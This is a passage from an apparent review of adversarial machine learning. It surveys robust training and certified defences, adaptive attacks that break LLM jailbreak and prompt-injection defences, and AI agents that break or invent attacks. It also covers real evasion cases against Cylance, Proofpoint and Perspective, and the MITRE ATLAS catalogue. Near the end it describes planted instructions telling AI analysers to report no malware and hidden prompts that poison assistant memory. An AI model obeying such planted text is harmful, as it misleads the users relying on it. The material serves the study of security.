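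Many of the defences would be hard to test. Carlini and colleagues chose 211 varied defences whose designers had released code, but after a few hours' work on each, they could get the code from only 46 papers to run. They blame outdated software and missing instructions, and don't suggest that the other papers were wrong. But a company that wanted to adopt one of these defences would face the same problems.

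### What held up better

Adversarial training survived, in a stronger form than that of Goodfellow and colleagues. Madry and colleagues described it in 2017 as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ max loss(θ, x + δ, y), over every change δ within the budget ε ].

The inner part is an attack that searches for the most damaging permitted change to each training image. The outer part is ordinary training on the changed images. Madry and colleagues approximated the inner part with several steps of projected gradient descent.

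Adversarial training needs a multi-step attack because a network trained against a one-step attack can learn to mask its gradient, which stops that attack but not one that takes several smaller steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried to break the version of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, but did not disprove its claimed robustness.

The standard comparison uses the CIFAR-10 photographs and allows each pixel value to change by 8/255.

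| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Madry and colleagues, 2017) | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues, 2017) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images (2019) | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Larger network and far more data (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last two rows are results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. This is usually a harder test than projected gradient descent, which was used for the first two rows. Designers could learn to beat a fixed set too, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and scores each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

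These gains are real, but they required much more computing. Madry and colleagues used seven attack steps for each update, so training took about eight times as many gradient computations as usual. Accuracy on clean images also fell by about eight percentage points in their experiment. Larger networks and more data have recovered most of that loss, but they require even more computing.

An accuracy of 73.7% under attack is also far from secure. If the chances are independent, an attacker with five pictures to choose from has about a 78% chance that at least one gets a wrong label. The figure applies only to changes within the budget used in training, which doesn't cover stickers, rotations or larger changes. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however large the networks became. They estimated that people would do no better, because some permitted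 changes to such small pictures alter what the picture shows.

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the label, so no cleverer attack within that limit can break it. The best-known kind that works on large photographs is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't turn a large majority into a minority. If σ is the strength of the noise and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, the label is safe against any change with an L₂ length below

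R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label for 49% of ImageNet test images against changes of length up to 0.5. The noise lowered accuracy on clean images to 67%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. Certifying each image required classifying 100,000 noisy copies of it. The guarantee also covers only small changes. An image of 224 × 224 colour pixels has 150,528 values, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by about a third of one brightness level. Other certification methods analyse the network layer by layer, and Zhang reports that guarantees for small models often don't extend to larger ones.

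### The same mistakes with language models

Designers of defences for language models went back to testing against fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call this worse than the practice in image research ten years earlier. They adaptively attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

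In each of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes wordings, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best to propose more. In one version, another language model suggests the changes. In a second, that model's parameters also change as it learns what works. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against some of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
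|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 2% | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | – | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | – | 71% |
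| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | – | 76% |

MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. When the researchers assumed the attacker knew about it, the attack's success rate rose to 95%.

They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the participants, since only one of the hundreds had to succeed in each case. Still, the result differs from image research, where a short program finds adversarial examples far better than any person could. Against language models, the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues takes 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials for a string of 20 tokens.

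Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power and, against the detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. They justify this by saying they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to beat. That is the right test for a claim of robustness, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, and the researchers recommend detectors as a way to stop careless attackers. The success rates can't be used to rank the defences either, because the team tested each defence as its original paper had.

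Newer benchmarks include attackers that adapt. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which extends two existing tests of prompt injection, a language model repeatedly rewrites the planted instructions, learning only whether each attempt worked. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) has language models attack each other in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. Repetition alone could account for much of that rise, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. The rates are far below those reported by Nasr and colleagues, but the tasks, models and attackers all differ, so the gap isn't evidence that defences have improved. Whether attackers learn or just persist, a test that allows only one attempt greatly understates how often they would succeed against a deployed assistant.

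### AI agents that break defences

Breaking a defence used to take an expert days or weeks. AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents (language models that write and run code) can do it alone. The agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a set limit. It succeeds if the defended network's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark has 51 defences as implemented by their designers or other researchers, and 24 that teachers had rewritten as exercises.

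In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their agents together broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real-world defences. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30% respectively. In an earlier version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real-world defences to run in the required form and obtained a usable gradient for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and the full attack on 11. Hidden gradients stopped the agent much as they had misled the defences' designers. In one case, it wrote its own gradient for a step that had none, and the result was unrelated to the direction of an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

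Old software offers little protection, and several generations of models have appeared since Opus 4, so the 37% is best read as a mid-2025 result. The attacks were also cheap, costing about $0.50 to $4 per defence for the models in the earlier version.

*Claudini* (2026) went a step further by having agents invent attack algorithms instead of applying known ones. The agents began with the code and results of more than 30 published methods for finding adversarial suffixes. They proposed a new method, tested it, studied the result and repeated this about 100 times. The algorithms they produced were then tried on two models with public parameters, using requests or targets that the agents hadn't seen:

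- On a safety filter from OpenAI, the best new algorithm got 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons past the filter. The best published method managed 47.5%.
- On the larger version of Meta SecAlign, the best new algorithm made the model follow a planted instruction in all of 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed it on other models, for a different task.

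Both are white-box results on small test sets, and the planted instruction only asked for one harmless word. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning parts of old methods, and the researchers say new ideas were rare. They argue that designers should have to run this kind of search before claiming a defence works. Designers could then no longer excuse weak evaluation by saying that a good adaptive attack takes scarce expertise.

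### Tools, contests and rewards

Free software made attacks easy to reproduce well before agents did. Goodfellow, Papernot and colleagues released the CleverHans library in 2016, and Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox followed. A student with one graphics card could run the standard attacks on a public dataset in an afternoon. No study measures how many papers these libraries led to, but *Claudini* includes a related experiment. When Claude Opus 4.6 had one published attack and internet access instead of the whole collection, its best attack was far weaker. Its loss was 2.12 compared with 0.12 (lower is stronger), and GPT-5.5's was 6.03 compared with 1.06. Human researchers presumably benefit from a shared collection too.

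Contests gave people another reason to publish. Google researchers ran one at the NIPS conference in 2017, in which teams submitted attacks and defences that the organisers tested against each other. The team that won both attack tracks published its method, which added a momentum term to the fast gradient sign step. The method became a standard way to make adversarial examples that transfer to other models.

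Academic rewards probably matter more. An attack paper needs to show only one failure, while a defence paper claims that a whole class of attacks will fail, and a single counterexample refutes it. Carlini says that someone who has spent six months on a defence has no reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave nothing to publish. Reviewers cannot reliably do this testing either, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving between 50 and 100 defence papers, more than the few experts in evaluation could check. He also thinks that reviewers rejected careful papers with modest claims, such as protection against an attacker with limited access, in favour of broad claims that were nearly always wrong.

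This judgement comes from an insider who made his reputation by breaking defences, but the thirteen cases support what he says about weak evaluation. Zhang makes a similar argument and offers no tested remedy. Better incentives would have exposed bad defences sooner, but they might not have produced many good ones. Adversarial training has had talented researchers, an honest public leaderboard and enormous computing power. After seven years, the best network still misclassified more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack, while ordinary networks classify almost all of the unaltered images correctly.

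## Which attacks have hit working products, and do they resemble the published ones?

Most of the papers and defences counted so far concern research models. Documented attacks on working products are much rarer. The best-documented ones target filters for malware, email and abusive comments, which people have a constant incentive to evade.

### A program has to keep working

Nobody will notice if an attacker changes a pixel value in an image from 120 to 121. But a program is a list of instructions, with addresses that determine where the processor goes next, so changing a single byte can turn one instruction into another or send the processor to the wrong place. The altered file might get past a detector but then crash, making it useless to the attacker.

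Many detectors also convert a file into features before scoring it, such as the number of sections it has or the system functions it uses. An attacker can use the gradient to find which features to change, but not how to build a program that has them. Pierazzi and colleagues described this in 2020 as the gap between the feature space and the problem space. Suppose the gradient shows that using one more harmless system function would lower a file's malware score. Adding the function lengthens a table in the file, which changes the file's size and perhaps its layout. Those may also be features, so the attacker can't change each feature separately, as she can with pixels.

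The usual way around this is to add material that the program never uses. In 2018 Kolosnjaji and colleagues used gradients to choose bytes to append to malware files. Changing less than 1% of each file gave them a high probability of evading a neural network that reads raw bytes.

### Text borrowed from a game

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!*, published by the Australian security company Skylight Cyber in July 2019, described a way around it. The product included the model, so anyone who installed the product could take the model apart. White-box access seems unrealistic for an online service, but it is quite realistic for software that runs on the customer's own computer.

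The product's log showed a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. Skylight's researchers worked out how to run the scoring code themselves and observed its steps. The code extracted 7,000 features from a file, reduced these to 256 numbers, transformed those into another 256, and combined them into a single score. A separate mechanism compared the file with a few dozen known families of programs and could override the score.

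The researchers first considered disguising malware as one of the approved programs. They dropped the idea because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. They then noticed that many of the main model's features depended only on which strings, or runs of text, a file contained. These were easier to change, because anyone can add text to a program, whereas removing a section takes skilled work.

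The researchers could not read the strings that Cylance's model checked for, because it stored them only in scrambled form. But the list of approved programs included an online game. They guessed that Cylance had retrained the model to accept the game, and that the model now gave too much weight to the game's text. When they attached this text to a password-stealing tool, the tool's score rose from −852 to 999.

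The method worked on all ten of the most common malware families of May 2019. In a larger test, adding the text more than once got 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) accepted. The researchers also ran modified files on machines protected by Cylance to check that nothing else stopped them.

This is the good word attack from the early spam papers, with text from a game instead of the word "meeting". Skylight's researchers, who said they were not AI experts, had access to every parameter of the model but computed no gradients. *Case Studies Page*, an early catalogue of attacks, attributes their success to the mechanism that overrides the main score. But according to Skylight's own account, the added text changed the main score, and the list of approved programs only gave the researchers a clue about which text to try. Deleting the list would therefore not have fixed the weakness.

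Cylance learned of the problem on the day Skylight published it and issued a patch three days later. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance had found a success rate of 50% in its own tests, and SC Media reports that the company disputed the term "universal bypass". Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw. Skylight replied in September that the method still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

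The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, did not expect an easy solution. It thought the remaining features would "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It argued by analogy with networks that recognise faces and road signs, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes deception harder. It advised makers of security products to keep their older detection methods alongside machine learning.

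### A mail filter that published its scores

Proofpoint sells software that filters companies' email. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that an attacker could collect scores from the headers of filtered messages, train a copy of the filter, and use the copy to write emails that score well. Will Pearce and Nick Landers, researchers at Silent Break Security, did this. Their attack is similar to Papernot and colleagues' substitute-model attack, but the copy learns from numerical scores instead of labels alone.

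Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. The company argued that the copied engine handles only spam and not malware, that the exposed score is an intermediate one, and that most customers also use a newer engine that updates continuously and scores each recipient's mail separately. It also updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would soon be out of date. It recommended that customers reject mail to addresses that don't exist, so that outsiders no longer receive bounced messages containing scores. Customers could also turn the scores off, which the company said would not make the product less effective.

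These are reasonable grounds for calling the danger limited, but they come from the vendor, which accepts in the same document that the flaw affected every version of the product. Neither the official description nor the case record gives a success rate, so it isn't clear how many of the researchers' emails would have reached an inbox protected by both engines.

### Misspelled insults

In February 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw opened a demonstration of Perspective, a service that scores how "toxic" a comment is. They had trained it on comments rated by panels of ten people, and the New York Times planned to use it to flag abuse for its moderators. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered the rude words by hand in nine insulting sentences from the demonstration's examples (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). They doubled or swapped letters,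 put a dot inside a word, or spaced the letters out.

| Version of the nine sentences | Average toxicity score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 79–91% |
| Rude words misspelled | 14% | 2–20% |
| Insult negated with "not" | 76% | 65–84% |

The last row shows the opposite error. Adding "not" to an insult reversed its meaning but hardly lowered the score. Later that year, Jia and Liang's reading comprehension tests showed the same insensitivity to changes in meaning.

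A misspelling that worked in one sentence tended to work in others, so users could compile and share a dictionary of them. Random misspellings worked less well, so useful ones had to be found by trial and error. Hosseini and colleagues used only nine sentences and kept changing each one until it worked, so their results don't give a success rate. They attacked a public demonstration that its makers described as early research, so the test doesn't show how much abuse would have got past a newspaper's moderators.

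The researchers considered several defences and saw a drawback in most. Training on misspelled insults would help, but nobody can list every variant. A spell checker would catch many of them but might raise more false alarms. A website could also block users whom the filter repeatedly flags, which resembles the penalty for flagged queries that Debenedetti and colleagues later studied.

Google's documentation advised against using the models for fully automatic moderation because they "make too many errors", according to *Not-in-Perspective* (2026). The paper, which tries to fix the problem with negation, also reports that an initial check found no significant improvement since 2017. If that is right, the weakness lasted nine years even though the service's makers knew about it. Most people could think of misspelling an insult without reading the research.

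### What MITRE's catalogue contains

The most systematic record of such cases is ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue. MITRE and Microsoft released it with a group of companies and universities in autumn 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and renamed it in spring 2021 (Eidson, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*). Like ATT&CK, the catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions that security teams already used, it groups attackers' methods by purpose. It illustrates them with case studies.

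The catalogue had 13 case studies when its website opened in June 2021, according to Hack Liberty's copy, and 33 in the September 2025 version, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training site CyberDefenders, gives a total of 57 for the May 2026 release. MITRE's own article from that spring, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), gives no total but includes a figure of more than 20 new case studies from a project that began in 2024.

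The catalogue grew by 20 cases in its first four years and, if the training site's count is right, by 24 in the next eight months. Some of that growth comes from better recording, because by then sixteen companies were helping and MITRE had simplified submissions and moved to monthly releases.

The catalogue's case studies include exercises, in which researchers or an organisation's own staff play the attacker, as well as real attacks, so CyberDefenders' description of them as "real attacks on real systems" is misleading. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, for instance, labels the Proofpoint case an exercise. Since September 2025 MITRE has made a similar distinction for methods. A method is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A single incident is enough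 for a method to be labelled "realized", so the label doesn't show whether the method is common.

The eleven cases in the original catalogue are few enough to sort by who acted and whether a program searched for the altered input.

| Case | Who acted | Computed alteration? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with injected face video | Criminals | No |
| Tay | Twitter users | No |
| Rewritten ransomware on VirusTotal | Unknown | No |
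| Open access to Clearview AI's code | Security researcher | No |
| Copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 | Researchers | No |
| Cylance | Security researchers | No |
| Proofpoint | Security researchers | Yes |
| Google, Bing and Systran translation | Academics | Yes |
| Internal Microsoft Azure service | Microsoft's own testers | Yes |
| Microsoft product for small devices | Microsoft's own testers | Yes |
| Commercial face identification | MITRE's own testers | Yes |

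Eight of the eleven cases were research or exercises, and only the face video fraud was clearly a crime. Five involved computed alterations, and researchers or testers carried out all five. Two cases are a little harder to classify. The ransomware isn't counted among the five because, although someone used a program to rewrite it, the record doesn't suggest that the program was searching for a detector's mistakes. Proofpoint is counted because the researchers used a program to search their copy of the filter, although they changed ordinary wording.

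Two of the cases weren't attacks on a model's behaviour. In one, a researcher got into the code of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, because it had left registration open to anyone. According to the catalogue, he used no adversarial machine learning. In the other, researchers made a copy of GPT-2 by following OpenAI's published description and gathering similar data.

The translation case is closest to the academic literature. Wallace, Stern and Song queried the public services, trained an imitation model on the answers, and used it to find inputs that made Google's and Systran's websites mistranslate chosen words, produce vulgar output or drop sentences. In the original description of the Azure case, the testers used a valid account to find the model file and its training data, then looked for adversarial examples offline. An ordinary security lapse thus gave them the white-box access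 assumed in academic papers. CyberDefenders instead says that the testers rebuilt the model from queries alone.

This small set is not representative of all attacks. The editors chose cases for their effect on working systems and asked contributors to make sure they had permission to share them. Researchers can easily meet that condition, but a company that has lost money to an attack may prefer to say nothing. Four of the entries, including the one clear crime, cite no public source. MITRE's newer entries also differ from these, since many concern language models and agents.

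Predictions made at the time went far beyond what has been recorded. Eidson cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. Microsoft had quoted a narrower version, in which the 30% referred only to AI cyberattacks. ATLAS doesn't count attacks, so it can't be used to test either version, but the 33 cases it had collected by late 2025, many of them exercises, don't support the broader one.

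### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Researchers had questioned the field's assumptions before the catalogue existed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Goodfellow (who had proposed the fast gradient sign method) and colleagues looked for real situations in which an attacker must keep her changes too small to notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, and a spammer can rewrite her whole message. Limiting the size of perturbations had made papers easy to compare, but many papers presented the limit as a description of a security threat.

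They also pointed out that an attacker who can choose her input may not need to alter it. If a filter misses 5% of banned images, she can try different images until one passes. If the attempts are independent, 20 of them give her a 64% chance of success. A defence against small perturbations doesn't fix these mistakes. If it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as adversarial training usually does, it makes them more frequent.

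Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry put the criticism in the title of their 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. In one case study, they looked at a company's phishing detector, which compares the appearance of web pages with that of well-known brands to catch imitations. They examined phishing pages that had given the detector trouble and found simple tricks. The phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched a logo, written the brand's name in a different style, or left the logo out.

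A blurred logo may also be the work of a careless phisher who doesn't know about the detector, so the pages don't prove that anyone was trying to evade machine learning. This strengthens the criticism, because it means that a detector can fail without a deliberate attack. Tricks that get a page past the software, such as removing the logo, may make the victim suspicious. Draganovic and colleagues tested this in 2023 by showing 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, and some of the well-made ones deceived most participants.

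Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to describe attackers in terms of cost. Suppose that a phisher can make pages for $1 each and that 5% of those with blurred logos get through. Adding a computed pattern instead would get 50% through but cost $5,000 to prepare. For 100 successful pages, blurring costs $2,000 and the computed pattern $5,200. For 1,000, blurring costs $20,000 and the computed pattern $7,000. The computed pattern is cheaper only above about 278 successful pages, and the phisher has to pay for the preparation again whenever the company changes its model. On these invented figures, a small-scale phisher has good reason to ignore the academic literature.

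### Three replies

Researchers who study stronger attacks reply that a security test should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Defenders may not know when criminals have learned something new, and a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge will also survive one with less. Nasr and colleagues justified their expensive attacks on language model defences this way.

The argument is sound about what the attacker knows, but it doesn't justify limiting the changes she can make. In a test with a small perturbation budget, she has every parameter of the model but can't use a sticker, a blurred logo or a page of borrowed text, so her options are narrower than an ordinary vandal's. Gilmer and colleagues were objecting to this limit, and the argument about knowledge doesn't answer them.

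Another reply is that attacks get cheaper. In the phishing example, if preparation cost $50 instead of $5,000, the computed attack would be the better choice from the third successful page. In the AutoAdvExBench tests, using AI agents cost a few dollars for each defence attacked, though the agents failed against most of the real ones. Attackers can also profit from difficult work done by others. Skylight had to take a product apart, but the result was a block of text, and the CERT Coordination Center warned that unsophisticated attackers could attach it to any program they had. Criminals have long used other people's research this way, so they may yet start using gradients in their own work.

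The third reply is that the public record misses many attacks. A successful evasion attack produces a wrong answer that looks ordinary, and *Case Studies Page* notes that machine learning systems often have little or no logging or alerting. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, and MITRE has set up a scheme for organisations to share incidents anonymously. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), Grosse and colleagues combined published reports with incidents they had collected themselves and reached a total of only 32, many of which came from neglecting ordinary security practice.

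Missing reports make the number of attacks uncertain, but they explain why the known ones are crude only if computed attacks go unnoticed more often than crude ones. That is possible, since a computed change can be hard to see. The phishing evidence has the same gap, because Apruzzese and colleagues could examine only pages that somebody had recognised as phishing. But the company saw those pages in its normal work, without depending on victims to report them, and they still appeared to use simple methods.

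### What practitioners say

Surveys of the people who build these systems help fill the gap, although none is large. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems. This appears to be the source of the Microsoft figure, quoted by Eidson, that 89% of organisations were unprepared. The percentage would then be based on only 28 organisations, all of which had agreed to talk to a company with an interest in the subject.

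The organisations named poisoning more often than any other attack as a worry. Kumar and colleagues thought Tay might be the reason, so one badly documented incident may have shaped industry's fears more than hundreds of papers about altered images.

Grosse and colleagues have questioned practitioners in more detail in a series of studies. For the first, which Bieringer led and published in 2022, the researchers interviewed 15 people and had them draw their systems. The participants often confused attacks on machine learning with other security problems. They also thought about whole workflows, in which a model is one part among many, whereas most papers attack a model on its own. A survey of 139 practitioners followed the same year. Those who already knew about machine learning security perceived the threats differently from those who did not, so it is hard to treat how concerned practitioners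 are as a measure of danger.

The largest study, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), compared the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack with how 271 practitioners used AI. Every kind of attack was possible somewhere in the sample, but the papers often assumed the attacker had access to information that she would seldom have in practice. This supports a narrower criticism than the one in the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper. The published attacks can happen, but the conditions they require are less common than the literature implies.

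All of these studies came before companies began connecting language models to email, files and web pages on a large scale. In January 2025 Microsoft's testers, including Kumar, summarised what they had learned from attacking more than 100 generative AI products. One lesson was that breaking an AI system doesn't require gradients. Simple methods, such as hand-written prompts, often worked just as well, and the testers recommended looking for weaknesses in the whole system, not just the model. They chose their own methods and targets, so their lessons reflect the judgement of experienced attackers and don't measure crime.

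Signs of real attackers have since appeared, and these attackers also use plain words. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a malware sample that someone had uploaded to VirusTotal from the Netherlands. It contained a message instructing any AI model that analysed the file to report that it had found no malware. The message did not work on the two OpenAI models that Check Point tried. The sample looked unfinished, so it may have been an experiment.

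A Microsoft report from February 2026 gives clearer evidence of a motive. It describes companies that hid instructions behind website buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button sent the visitor's assistant instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. In 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but it did not establish how many had changed an assistant's later answers. The companies were ordinary businesses, and they could use ready-made tools to write the instructions.
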